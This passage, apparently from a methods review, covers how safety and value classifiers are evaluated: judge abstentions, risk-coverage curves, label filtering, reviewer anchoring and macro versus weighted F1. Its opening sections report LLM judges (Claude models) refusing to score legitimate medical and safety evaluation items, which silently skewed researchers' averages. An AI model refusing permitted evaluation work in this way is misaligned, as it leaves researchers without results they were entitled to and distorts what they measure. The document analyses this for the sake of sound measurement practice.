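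Real judges behave similarly. Sonnet's refusals in *JudgeSense* came on a task drawn from a medical collection about COVID-19, and it refused no questions about general facts or summary quality. On the same medical prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of calls and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. A cautious judge is plausibly most likely to refuse the texts an evaluator most needs labelled, such as a detailed answer about a pathogen.

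The clearest case comes from *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026), which describes a small language model for Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers used Claude to score models' responses from 1 to 10, including responses to six prompts in a safety category. Claude refused to score any response to two of the six, regardless of which model wrote it or what it contained. The provider's system returns such a refusal as a normal reply instead of an error, so the software averaged the other four scores. The researchers later found the same gap in eight earlier results files.

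Every model was missing scores for the same two prompts, so the models were still compared on the same items, but their averages for the whole category are uncertain. The project's final model averaged 9.00 on the four scored prompts. Its two missing scores could each have been from 1 to 10, so its average over all six prompts could be between 6.3 and 9.3. A rival that averaged 9.75 could be between 6.8 and 9.8. Menezes and colleagues now print the number of scored items beside each average and count the judge's refusals for each model. They recommend that anyone who uses an LLM judge on sensitive material do something similar.

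Deliberate abstentions cluster too. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a content moderation system that compares each post with a library of labelled cases. A case gets a vote only if it resembles the post closely enough, and the threshold is higher for cases where the risk is only implied. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human moderator. This should send more of the subtle posts to people, which is sensible, but it also means that the posts the system labels by itself are probably easier than average.

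### Comparing classifiers that answered different items

When two classifiers leave different items unanswered, their selective accuracies are measured on different sets of items. One remedy is to compare them only on items that both answered. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this for the three Claude models on the medical task. All three answered 187 of the 250 items under both wordings, and scoring only those items changed each model's result by less than one percentage point. Refusals therefore do not explain the differences between the three models.

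Results on the shared items don't establish how a model would have behaved on the others, however, and the shared items are largely those that the most cautious judge answered. For Sonnet, refusals left 130 of the 500 pairs of verdicts without a result. Its agreement with itself was therefore between 48.6% (if every missing pair disagreed) and 74.6% (if every one agreed). Bellibatlu and colleagues prefer publishing this wide range to publishing a single figure that depends on an assumption nobody can check. They add that rewording a question can change whether a model answers, so refusals are part of the effect they are trying to measure.

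Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, face the same problem in judging whether an AI agent has done harm. One of their judges reads the record of the agent's actions, and another inspects the files, web pages and other traces the agent left behind. A judge that has not seen the relevant evidence returns "undefined". The researchers count this as an abstention and report coverage beside every recall figure. Counting it as "no harm" would have treated a lack of evidence as evidence that the agent did no harm.

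This comparison of judges also includes only episodes where both gave a verdict. In one collection this keeps 147 of 150 episodes, but in a set of browser tasks it keeps just 49 of 75. Of the 22 harmful episodes among those 49, the judge that inspected the traces caught 21 and the judge that read the record caught five. Dropping a third of the episodes is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but it would make a gap of a few points hard to trust. The restriction also leaves out an advantage of having two judges, since an operator could act on one judge's verdict when the other abstains.

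In other 2026 work, Chetvergov and colleagues count unanswered items as errors, while *SafePyramid* reports them separately. Counting them as errors prevents a classifier from raising its score by declining difficult items. But a single figure doesn't show whether the classifier was often wrong or often failed to answer, and these faults have different remedies. A better fix for the worked example is to report all three outcomes: the classifier was right on 86.2% of conversations, was wrong on 8.9%, and gave no usable answer on 4.9%.

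### Risk-coverage curves

Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each label, and an operator can make them abstain when the score falls below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff lowers coverage and, if less confident answers are wrong more often, raises selective accuracy. A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off. To draw one, an evaluator sorts the items from the most to the least confident answer, then computes the share of wrong answers among the first item, the first two, the first three and so on. This share is the selective risk, 1 − s. If the curve stays low until coverage is high, most of the classifier's mistakes are among its least confident answers.

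To compare many methods with a single number, researchers usually use the area under this curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident mistakes. If only the most confident answer is wrong, selective risk starts at 100% and is still 50% after two items and 33% after three.

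In general, a mistake in position r among n items adds

(1/n) × (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/n)

to the area. With 1,000 items, a mistake in first place adds almost eleven times as much as one in 500th place. As a result, AURC can get better when a classifier becomes less accurate and its confidence scores become less informative.

Traub and colleagues propose the generalized risk, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of items, answered or not. In the worked example it is 89 out of 1,000, or 8.9%, while the selective risk is 89 out of 951, or 9.4%. The area under the generalized risk curve (AUGRC) is the share of items that get a wrong answer without warning, averaged over all levels of coverage. Under this measure, a mistake in first place counts only about twice as much as one in 500th place.

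For answers that are simply right or wrong, AUGRC depends on just two things. One is a, the accuracy when the classifier answers everything. The other is q, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The formula is

AUGRC = a(1 − a)(1 − q) + (1 − a)²/2.

If a is 90%, the AUGRC is 5% when the confidence scores are no better than random (q = 0.5) and 0.5% when they are perfect (q = 1).

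Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence on six sets of images, and on five of the sets the top three depended on which summary metric they used. On one well-known set, a method ranked higher under AURC even though it was less accurate and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The better method had made 446 mistakes, and a few very confident ones badly worsened its score. The researchers found that many of the images behind those confident mistakes were ambiguous or had the wrong reference label. People disagree about harm and values more than they do about photographs of everyday objects, so AURC may be even less reliable for safety and value classifiers.

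An operator who has already chosen a cutoff has little use for the area under either curve. Selective risk and coverage at that cutoff describe how the system will behave, and Traub and colleagues accept selective risk for this use. The curves also account only for abstentions based on a confidence score. If a judge refuses to answer a quarter of the items, its curve stops at 75% coverage, because changing the cutoff can't recover the refused items.

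### When is it fair to drop them?

Dropping unanswered items is most defensible when the system sends them to people. In Tsymbalov's system, an LLM's label is kept only if the model assigns it a high enough probability, and human annotators handle the rest. This can make sense when a mistake is worse than an extra review. Counting each referral as an error would then penalize the classifier for working as designed.

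The accuracy of the whole system is

c × s + (1 − c) × h,

where h is how often people are right on the items they receive. This equals the selective accuracy s exactly when h = s. Reporting selective accuracy as the accuracy of the system therefore assumes that people do as well on the referred items as the classifier does on the rest. They may do better, since they can take their time, or worse, since the referred items tend to be harder. An evaluator can find out by checking a sample of their decisions.

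Without human reviewers, the unanswered items need a default. The table shows four treatments of the 49 conversations in the worked example. Here an answer is right if it correctly labels a conversation as safe or harmful, regardless of category.

| Unanswered conversations | Accuracy | Recall of harm | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped from the test | 92.4% | 87.8% | 6.5% |
| Let through | 90.9% | 79.5% | 6.3% |
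| Blocked | 89.8% | 89.0% | 10.0% |
| Sent to people who are right 95% of the time | 92.6% | 88.5% | 6.4% |

Dropping the unanswered conversations gives results close to those of a system with good human reviewers, but it makes both automatic systems look better than they are. The system that lets these conversations through misses many more harmful ones, and the system that blocks them stops 30 more safe ones. The operator of an automatic system should therefore score unanswered items according to what the system will do with them.

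An operator that uses human reviewers also has to pay them. At the coverage in the worked example, a service with a million conversations a day would send 49,000 to reviewers. At two minutes each, that is more than 1,600 hours of work a day, or about 200 full-time shifts. The moderation system that Lu and colleagues describe reached a recall of 90.1% on the riskiest posts in one test, but such a result would have to be judged quite differently if moderators had to handle 20% of posts instead of 1%. Selective accuracy is a fair headline figure for such systems if it is reported with the share of referred items, preferably broken down by category.

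Dropping items can make scoring stricter. When an AI agent crashes before doing anything, there is no harm to find, so a judge that always answers "no harm" would be marked correct. Setia and colleagues exclude crashed and garbled runs for this reason.

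## Which items and whose labels is the classifier tested against?

Items the classifier leaves unlabelled drop out of a test. Evaluators also remove items that it did label, and some show reviewers the classifier's labels and ask only whether they approve. Removing labelled items or asking only for approval can make a test easier before scoring begins.

### Leaving out other kinds of harm

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) compared Meta's safety classifier of the same name with two older moderation services, OpenAI's and one called Perspective. The services' harm categories did not line up with Meta's six, so the researchers had to decide how to score one category at a time. "1-vs-all" scoring counts items in the chosen category as positives and everything else as negatives, including items that are harmful in some other way. "1-vs-benign" scoring drops those other harmful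 items, so only safe ones serve as negatives.

The items that 1-vs-benign scoring drops are often the hardest negatives, since a classifier is more likely to confuse fraud with blackmail than with a cake recipe. Inan and colleagues warn that this scoring "can produce optimistic results" for this reason.

In the worked example, the classifier labels 172 conversations as fraud. Of these, 120 are actually fraud, 40 are safe, eight concern self-harm and four concern weapons. Precision under 1-vs-all is 120/172, or 69.8%. Dropping the self-harm and weapons conversations removes 12 errors, so precision rises to 120/160, or 75.0%. Recall stays at 80%, because every fraud conversation remains in the test.

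The rise is small because only 50 of the 850 other conversations are harmful. Suppose the test had 400 safe conversations and 200 of each kind of harm, and the classifier made each mistake at the same rate as before. It would label 300 conversations as fraud, of which 160 really were fraud, 80 were about weapons, 40 were about self-harm and 20 were safe. Precision would be 53.3% under 1-vs-all and 88.9% under 1-vs-benign. Meta's data looks more like this second mixture because nearly half of its 13,997 labelled prompts are harmful. An evaluator who used it to test for illegal weapons under 1-vs-benign would therefore drop almost half of the negatives.

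Inan and colleagues scored the competing services with the lenient method and Llama Guard with 1-vs-all, so any inflation favored the competitors. Llama Guard's precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was still 0.927 on prompts about planning crimes, against 0.596 for OpenAI's service and 0.534 for Perspective. Giving competitors the easier test makes Llama Guard's lead more convincing, but it does not correct for differences in policy. Neither service had a category for illegal weapons, and on those prompts OpenAI's service scored 0.035 and Perspective 0.054.

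1-vs-benign is a fair method for an operator who blocks every kind of harm, since confusing fraud with self-harm doesn't change what that operator blocks. It misleads a team that reviews only suspected fraud. A precision of 75.0% would lead the team to expect that 43 of its 172 conversations are not fraud, when the actual number is 52.

### Removing labels that conflict with a policy

The 16% of public benchmark items that Ovalle and colleagues filtered out had labels that two judge models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, both rejected under Iris's policy. The filter covered ten benchmark sets, on which the researchers tested Iris Content Guard and six other models that received Iris's policy in their prompts. The table gives the average F1 over the four sets of user requests:

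| Model | All requests | After filtering | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 81.9% | 87.4% | 5.5 |
| Iris Content Guard | 81.6% | 94.1% | 12.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.9% | 94.2% | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.0% | 94.0% | 17.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76.7% | 93.5% | 16.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 72.2% | 88.6% | 16.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 69.0% | 86.2% | 17.2 |

Every model gained, but Shieldstral, a small safety classifier from Mistral AI, fell from first place to sixth.

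The judges rejected the labels of 31% of the requests labeled harmful and 3% of those labeled safe, and filtering removed these requests. A model that follows Iris's policy will tend to call the removed requests that were labeled harmful safe, and under the original labels each of these answers counts as missed harm.

The case for filtering is that such answers aren't mistakes, and policies do differ in ways that reverse the right answer. Under Llama Guard's policy, for example, a reply to someone who expresses an intent to self-harm is inappropriate unless it links to health resources, even if it is entirely supportive. A classifier built for a policy without that rule could reasonably accept the reply. Some of the original labels are therefore wrong under Iris's own policy, and the full-benchmark score is too low as a measure of how well Iris applies that policy.

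Even so, dropping the disputed items isn't the only remedy. If "harmful" is the wrong label under the policy, then "safe" is the right one, and a classifier that flags the item should lose credit for it. HarmBench, one of the four request sets, shows how much this matters. All 239 of its requests have a harmful label, and filtering removed 100 of them. The published F1 scores imply that Iris flagged 138 of the 139 remaining requests and 13 of the removed ones, while Shieldstral flagged 129 and 29. From these counts, one can work out what relabelling would have done:

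| F1 on HarmBench requests | Iris | Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| Disputed requests removed | 99.6% | 96.3% |
| Disputed requests relabelled as safe | 95.2% | 86.9% |

Removing the disputed requests hides the false alarms that both models would have had under Iris's policy, and Shieldstral would have had more. Relabelling the requests depends on the accuracy of the new labels, which two language models would supply here. It would be safer to have people apply the policy to the disputed requests, much as Mo and colleagues did for GuardZoo when their three labelling models disagreed.

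Both judges were also among the models being compared. Judges from outside the comparison would have been better, because filtering removes an item only when both judges reject its label, so it tends to remove mistakes they share. This would raise their scores even if every original label were right. A judge that was 80% accurate and shared three quarters of its mistakes with the other judge would rise to 80/85, or 94%. After filtering, GLM moved from third place to first and DeepSeek from fourth to third. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered results depend on these two models' decisions, and they publish the full results alongside them.

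The filter also makes public benchmarks look closer to saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish strong classifiers. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that these benchmarks are nearly saturated because many models exceed 95% on several of them. On the filtered sets, 15 of the 70 published scores are above 95%, compared with only one on the full sets. The full sets may be hard mainly because their labels follow other policies, in which case better classifiers would not score much higher. But the full results are more relevant to someone who wants to enforce a policy close to a benchmark's own.

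### When filtering hardly matters

The number of items removed says little about how much a filter will raise a score. If an evaluator removes a share d of the items, accuracy rises by

d × (a − r) / (1 − d),

where a is the classifier's accuracy on all items and r is its accuracy on the removed ones. A filter that removes items at random has no effect on average, because r then equals a.

Limiting the test to the 611 texts on which both people confirmed Chetvergov and colleagues' reference labels removes 38.9% of the texts. The models had been right on about 64.7% of the removed texts, so accuracy rose only from 68.3% to 70.6%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The HarmBench filter removed a similar share, 41.8%, but Iris had flagged only 13 of the 100 removed requests, so its recall rose from 63% to 99%.

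Chetvergov and colleagues had already filtered their texts heavily, so this result doesn't show that human confirmation makes little difference to value classifiers in general. Two language models labelled 43,165 candidates and agreed on the main value of 14,516, about a third. For each value, the researchers then took the 100 agreed texts with the highest scores, limiting how many could come from one source. Ordinary texts are probably harder to classify, so even 68.3% may be generous.

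The two labelling models may also have biased the reference labels. On the 50 texts where neither human annotator chose the reference label, the published averages imply that the tested models chose it about half the time. The annotators may have been wrong on some of these texts, but the tested models may also have agreed with the labels because language models share tendencies that people don't.

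Safety tests can also leave out hard items. In *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, Praharaj and Kasundra (2025) generated texts that were each meant to break two or three safety rules, and kept a text only if at least two of three language models matched the intended labels. This filter would remove texts that confuse language models. Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier, had an F1 of 70.1% on this test and 41.8% on BeaverTails, a public benchmark. The two tests also use different texts and labels, so the scores don't show how much of the gap comes from the filter.

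### What does approval measure?

Fixed reference labels are hard to use with classifiers that describe values in free text. The model that Huang and colleagues used to study Claude's conversations produced 3,307 different values, and no reviewer would have written exactly the same list for a conversation. The researchers therefore showed reviewers the model's output and asked them to judge it.

Six reviewers checked 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The researchers told them to "think of values they would have come up with" and verify that the model's list had "good coverage" of these. Reviewers also had to verify that the model's written reasoning made sense and was "not over- or under-inferring". The values listed for Claude passed in 79 of the 80 conversations (98.8%).

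Because of the instruction about coverage, reviewers were checking for missing values as well as wrong ones. But each reviewer gave one overall verdict while looking at the model's list and reasoning, so we can't tell from the result how many values the list missed. Huang and colleagues also list as a limitation that they did not test whether reviewers agreed with one another. In the same exercise, reviewers approved 90.0% of the labels for how Claude had responded to the user's values. The model chose each of these labels from seven options, so reviewers could spot a wrong one more easily than in the list of values.

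Broad values are especially easy to approve. "Helpfulness" fits almost any conversation with an assistant, so a reviewer will seldom object when it is listed and may not notice when it is missing. A 98.8% approval rate is therefore weak evidence that the true share of conversations expressing helpfulness is close to the reported 23.4%.

If reviewers see only the labels a classifier assigned and reject the wrong ones, the approval rate estimates precision. Estimating recall requires the labels the classifier should have assigned but didn't. In the worked example, a reviewer who checked the two conversations labelled "weapons" would approve both and report 100%, without seeing the eight the classifier missed.

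In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), a language model tagged sentences of AI-written medical advice with four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Two reviewers each accepted the tags on about 85.5% of 1,119 sentences, but the paper acknowledges that they did not check for missing tags. The sample included 184 sentences with no tags, which gave the reviewers nothing to reject. If they accepted all of these, each accepted about 83% of the tagged sentences.

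The researchers used the tags to estimate that models mention, on average, 86% of the values at stake in a case. Chandak and colleagues note that unsupported tags would make this estimate too high. Missing tags would make it too low. The approval rate gives some idea of how many tags are unsupported, but not of how many are missing.

It helps to show reviewers the negative labels as well. Pawar, Masud and colleagues did this in *Not What, But How* (2026), which tested language models that judge how chatbots frame their answers. For each label, two annotators answered "Is the assigned label correct?" They accepted 71% of the judgements that a response generalised about a group of people, and 98% to 100% of the judgements that it did not.

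A judge can miss a large share of rare cases even with a 98% approval rate for its negative labels. Suppose a judge with these approval rates flags 50 of 1,000 responses. About 36 of the flags would be right, but 2% of the 950 unflagged responses, or 19, would be misses, so recall would be about 65%.

### Do visible labels sway reviewers?

People tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, an effect known as anchoring. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) cites a 1993 study in which people who corrected a program's grammatical labels agreed with one another more than people who labelled from scratch. Agreement among reviewers who all saw the same suggestions is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right.

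*The LLM Effect* (2024) compares expert labels of transcripts made with and without a language model's suggestions. The experts' agreement with the model averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. The model's precision was 71.4% and its recall 79.5% against the labels made with suggestions, both significantly higher than against the labels made without them.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a larger, preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The workers marked which themes appeared in quotes from community conversations, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it. Some groups saw no suggestions, while others saw a language model's suggestions as text or as highlighted answers. Workers adopted the suggestions often enough to change how common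 each theme appeared, and the model scored significantly higher when it was tested against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. Workers with suggestions did no worse on questions that tested basic understanding, and in most comparisons they felt more confident. In the main experiment they also spent longer on each quote, averaging 66 to 79 seconds compared with 54 for workers without suggestions, although they had to rate how helpful the suggestions were as well.

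Anchoring also distorts comparisons between classifiers. Suppose two classifiers each match blind yes-or-no labels 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If reviewers see the first classifier's labels and accept half of those they would otherwise have rejected, its score rises to 85%. The second classifier's score falls to 64%, leaving it 21 points behind, because it loses credit for many answers that matched the blind labels.

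Seeing a model's labels may not always sway annotators much. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had two annotators check a model's emotion labels on 40 short Polish texts, then label without seeing the model's answers. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers kept the labels visible for another 160 texts. Forty texts are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the extra time matters when each text needs 24 yes-or-no decisions.

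Suggestions can also improve the labels. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators looked for clues about a speaker, such as whether the person is vegetarian. The labels they originally assigned were usually right, with precision above 90% for eight of nine labels, but recall was often around 50%. The model detected some clues that people had missed, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish doesn't look vegetarian. These figures come from a subset chosen for its disagreements, so the annotators probably missed less in the full collection. Still, if people miss many labels, some of the agreement gained by showing them suggestions comes from correcting those omissions.

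### Blind labels and their limits

Blind labelling, in which people do not see the classifier's answer, avoids anchoring but is a demanding test when several answers are defensible. Chandak and colleagues used both blind labelling and review of existing tags for the 50 medical dilemmas in their benchmark. Each dilemma has two possible decisions, each tagged as promoting, violating or being neutral towards each of the four principles. Physicians reviewed and sometimes corrected these tags before the researchers accepted a dilemma. When eight physicians later labelled the dilemmas without seeing the tags, their labels matched the tags 70% of the time, even though these physicians had helped to build or approve the benchmark.

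The physicians agreed with one another only 59% of the time, so the tags were not unusually poor. In 83% of the disagreements, one label was "neutral" and the other was not, so the physicians mostly disagreed about whether a principle was relevant at all. A reviewer can easily skip that judgement when the tags are already filled in.

The right method depends partly on how the classifier's output will be used. Someone who wants to show users a plausible list of values needs to know how many of those values a careful reader would accept, and approval measures that reasonably well. Someone who counts values across thousands of conversations also needs to know which values the classifier misses.

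If reviewers label the text before seeing the classifier's answer, as the annotators in *WhoSaidIt* did, the evaluator can count both how many of the classifier's labels they accept and how many of their own labels the classifier found. Huang and colleagues asked their reviewers to think of their own list of labels. If the reviewers had written that list down before seeing the model's output, the same 80 conversations would also have given an estimate of recall.

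## How do macro, micro and weighted averages differ?

A classifier with several categories has an F1 score for each, and papers usually average these scores into a single figure. The three common averages can differ by more than 0.20 on the same outputs, mainly because they give rare categories very different weight.

### Three averages of the same scores

Suppose there are K categories, and category i has nᵢ items in the reference labels and an F1 of F1ᵢ. The averages are:

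- macro-F1 = (F1₁ + … + F1_K) / K;
- weighted F1 = (n₁ × F1₁ + … + n_K × F1_K) / (n₁ + … + n_K);
- micro-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are totals over all categories.

In the worked example, an unanswered conversation counts as a miss for its category:

| Category | Conversations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 800 | 97.0% | 90.0% | 0.934 |
| Fraud | 150 | 69.8% | 80.0% | 0.745 |
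| Self-harm | 40 | 57.1% | 50.0% | 0.533 |
| Weapons | 10 | 100.0% | 20.0% | 0.333 |

Macro-F1 is 0.636 and weighted F1 is 0.884. The weapons category has a quarter of the weight in macro-F1 and 1% in weighted F1.

Micro-F1 is also 0.884 (1,724/1,951), matching weighted F1 only by coincidence. If a classifier gives every item exactly one label, each mistake is a false positive for one category and a false negative for another, so micro-F1 equals accuracy. Here micro-F1 is slightly above the strict accuracy of 86.2% because an unanswered conversation adds a false negative but no false positive.

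Researchers disagree about which average to prefer. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), a study of LLMs that sort software requirements, favours macro-F1 because the largest category can dominate weighted F1. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), which uses LLMs to code German survey answers, describes weighted F1 as a compromise between macro-F1 and accuracy. However, weighted F1 can be higher than both, as it is in the worked example, where the classifier has higher precision than recall on the huge safe class.

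### How much does the safe class add?

A classifier that labels all 1,000 conversations as safe has an F1 of 0.889 for the safe class and zero for every harm. Its macro-F1 is 0.222, but its weighted F1 is 0.711 and its micro-F1 is 0.800. A reader who saw only the weighted figure could easily mistake this useless classifier for a mediocre one.

Adding a class to an average raises it by w × (f − a), where w is the weight of the new class, f is its F1 and a is the average without it. The safe class has a weight of 0.80 in weighted F1 and 0.25 in macro-F1, so it adds 20 points to the first and 10 to the second. An evaluator can leave it out in two ways:

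| What the average covers | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four classes, all conversations | 0.636 | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Three harms, all conversations | 0.537 | 0.682 | 0.694 |
| Three harms, harmful conversations only | 0.600 | 0.778 | 0.791 |

The second row leaves out the F1 for the safe class but still penalises the classifier for labelling 50 safe conversations as fraud or self-harm. The third row leaves out the safe conversations themselves, as Mo and colleagues do for GuardZoo's category scores, so those false alarms are not counted. In all three rows, the macro average is well below the other two because the classifier does worst on the rarest harm.

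### Nineteen values, mostly absent

The averages diverge most when nearly every label is negative, as in value detection. The standard test comes from ValueEval'24, a competition to detect 19 values from a refined version of Schwartz's theory. The test's English version has 74,231 sentences from 2,648 news articles and party manifestos (Yeste and Rosso, 2026, *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*). The documents come from nine languages, and the organisers machine-translated the non-English ones.

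On average, a sentence has 0.58 value labels out of a possible 19. A classifier that never detects a value is therefore right on about 97% of the individual labels. It also exactly matches the labels of the 49% of test sentences that express no value, but its macro-F1 is zero.

The best official runs on the English version had a macro-F1 of 0.28. The two best runs overall used the original languages and scored 0.39 and 0.35. These scores are low but far better than chance, since labelling every sentence with all 19 values would score less than 0.06.

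Accuracy would be a poor way to rank such systems. If a value appears in 3% of sentences, a classifier with 28% precision and recall is right on 95.7% of them, while one that never assigns the value is right on 97%. Assigning the value improves accuracy only if more than half of those labels are correct, but a researcher looking for examples of a rare value might be willing to read three or four sentences to find one.

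Some of the shortfall comes from the reference labels. A separate team annotated each language, and the teams seem to have labeled differently, since 86% of the Hebrew sentences are marked as expressing a value, compared with 30% of the English and French ones. The curators also kept only the dominant values in each sentence, so a classifier can lose points for correctly detecting a secondary value.

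The average also hides large differences between values. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, the same researchers raised macro-F1 to 0.314 by giving a model the surrounding document and notes on the values. Yet none of their systems reached an F1 of 0.18 on humility, independent thought or avoiding upsetting others. They say that rarity alone does not explain this. A political scientist studying humility in manifestos would learn little from the 0.314.

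### Gaps in published results

Two 2026 studies of safety classifiers allow averages to be compared. Mo and colleagues report macro-F1 and micro-F1 across GuardZoo's 15 harm categories for systems including their own, RouteGuard, which passes each conversation to specialised classifiers. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to imitate Llama Guard 3 and tested them on 1,176 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. They report the F1 and number of prompts for each of seven categories, from which weighted F1 can be calculated.

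| Test | Classifier | Macro-F1 | Other average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardZoo, sources used in training | RouteGuard-8B | 0.710 | 0.722 (micro) | 1.2 |
| GuardZoo, new sources | RouteGuard-8B | 0.304 | 0.530 (micro) | 22.6 |
| GuardZoo, new sources | ShieldGemma-9B | 0.245 | 0.443 (micro) | 19.7 |
| GuardZoo, new sources | MLP router | 0.262 | 0.378 (micro) | 11.6 |
| AILuminate | Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.556 | 0.590 (weighted) | 3.4 |
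| AILuminate | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.503 | 0.532 (weighted) | 2.9 |
| AILuminate | DistilBERT | 0.500 | 0.533 (weighted) | 3.3 |
| AILuminate | MiniLM-L6 | 0.499 | 0.537 (weighted) | 3.8 |

The gaps on AILuminate are small because its categories are fairly balanced, with 76 to 300 prompts each. GuardZoo's new sources are two older collections of chatbot prompts and moderation examples, which probably contain few cases of some categories, such as harm by AI agents. Mo and colleagues could report that RouteGuard's score fell by 19 or 41 points on new sources, depending on which average they used.

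The choice of average can also change a ranking. On the new sources, the MLP router, a simpler way of choosing among the same specialised classifiers, beats ShieldGemma-9B on macro-F1 but loses to it on micro-F1. On AILuminate, the three small models rank in opposite orders under the two averages, although Cruz Filho and colleagues report confidence intervals far wider than the differences between the models' scores.

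### Where macro-F1 misleads

Macro-F1 is a better guide to rare harms than weighted F1, but a few items can change it noticeably. If the classifier in the worked example had answered one more weapons conversation correctly, its F1 for weapons would have risen from 0.333 to 0.462. That would have added 3.2 points to macro-F1 and 0.1 to weighted F1. Moral categories can have just as few test items. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs on one collection of 2,436 texts in which fewer than 1% concern fairness, so at most 24 texts determine a seventh of the average.

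A macro average gives every category equal weight, so it depends on how the categories are divided. AILuminate has 12 hazards, which Cruz Filho and colleagues merged into seven categories, partly because public training data was thin for some of them. Self-harm stayed separate, so its share of the average rose from 1/12 to 1/7. The refined list of Schwartz's values splits universalism in three, which raises its share from 1/10 to 3/19. In the worked example, merging self-harm and weapons into one category would raise macro-F1 from 0.636 to 0.728 without any change in the classifier's behaviour.

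A category that never occurs in the test also causes a problem if the classifier never predicts it, because its F1 is then 0/0 and the evaluator has to decide how to count it. Suppose the worked example had a fifth category, extortion, with no cases and no predictions. Macro-F1 would be 0.509 if the evaluator counted extortion's F1 as zero, 0.636 if they left it out and 0.709 if they counted it as one.

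Macro-F1 can even be higher when a classifier assigns a label far too often. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) considers a classifier that has no information about a label. If it never assigns the label, its F1 for that label is zero. If it assigns the label to everything, its recall is perfect and its F1 is 2b/(1 + b), where b is the label's prevalence. For a rare label this is tiny but still better than zero, and macro-F1 doesn't reflect how many false positives produced the gain.

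Suppose the classifier in the worked example could give each conversation several labels but could not recognise weapons. Adding "weapons" to all 1,000 conversations would raise its macro-F1 from 0.553 to 0.558, but the 990 false positives would cut its micro-F1 from 0.882 to 0.590.

When Lipton and colleagues assigned 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles using thresholds set to maximize macro-F1, the system put several very rare terms, including "Platypus", on more than a third of the test articles. Yeste and Rosso found milder overprediction in value detection, where a threshold tuned for macro-F1 produced 28% too many value mentions.

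Lipton and colleagues also argue that macro-F1 favours rare labels rather than treating all labels equally. If one label applies to half of the items and another to a tenth, a classifier that assigns both labels to every item gets F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.18, for a macro-F1 of 0.42. Perfect performance on the common label would raise the macro-F1 to 0.59, while perfect performance on the rare one would raise it to 0.83. A developer who wants a higher macro-F1 therefore has more to gain from improving on rare labels, which may or may not be the important ones.

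Macro-F1 can be more lenient than the F1 for a single class. *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) reports both the F1 for hateful posts and the macro-F1 over hateful and other posts. GPT-4o mini scored 0.43 on hateful posts and 0.58 on macro-F1, which implies an F1 of about 0.73 on other posts. The paper's own model scored 0.66 and 0.70. Its lead is 23 points on hateful posts, which matter most to a moderator, but only 12 on macro-F1, because the two models do about equally well on other posts.

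### Two formulas with one name

Some papers compute "macro-F1" by averaging precision and recall separately over the categories and then taking the harmonic mean of the two averages, rather than by averaging the F1 scores of the categories. In the worked example, average precision is 81.0% and average recall is 60.0%, so this method gives 0.689 instead of 0.636.

The second formula is more lenient because it never gives a lower figure than the first. It averages precision across categories before combining it with recall, so high precision in one category can offset low precision in another. In the worked example, the classifier has perfect precision on weapons because it used the label only twice, and this raises its score much more under the second formula.

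Opitz and Burst (2019) show in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. As an extreme example, suppose a test has 999 safe conversations and one harmful one, and a classifier flags everything except a single safe conversation. Precision is perfect for "safe" and almost zero for "harmful", while recall is the reverse. Both F1 scores are about 0.002, so the first formula, which averages them, also gives about 0.002. The second formula gives about 0.50 because it calculates F1 from average precision and average recall, which are both about 0.50.

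Opitz points out that with the second formula, random guessing has the advantage of scoring 1/K no matter how common each category is. That makes it easier to see whether a classifier has learned anything. Either formula can be reasonable, but a paper has to say which one it used.

### Averages across benchmarks

The same choice arises when a developer tests a classifier on several benchmarks. Averaging the benchmark scores equally gives a 300-item set as much weight as a 3,000-item set, while pooling the items lets the largest sets dominate the result.

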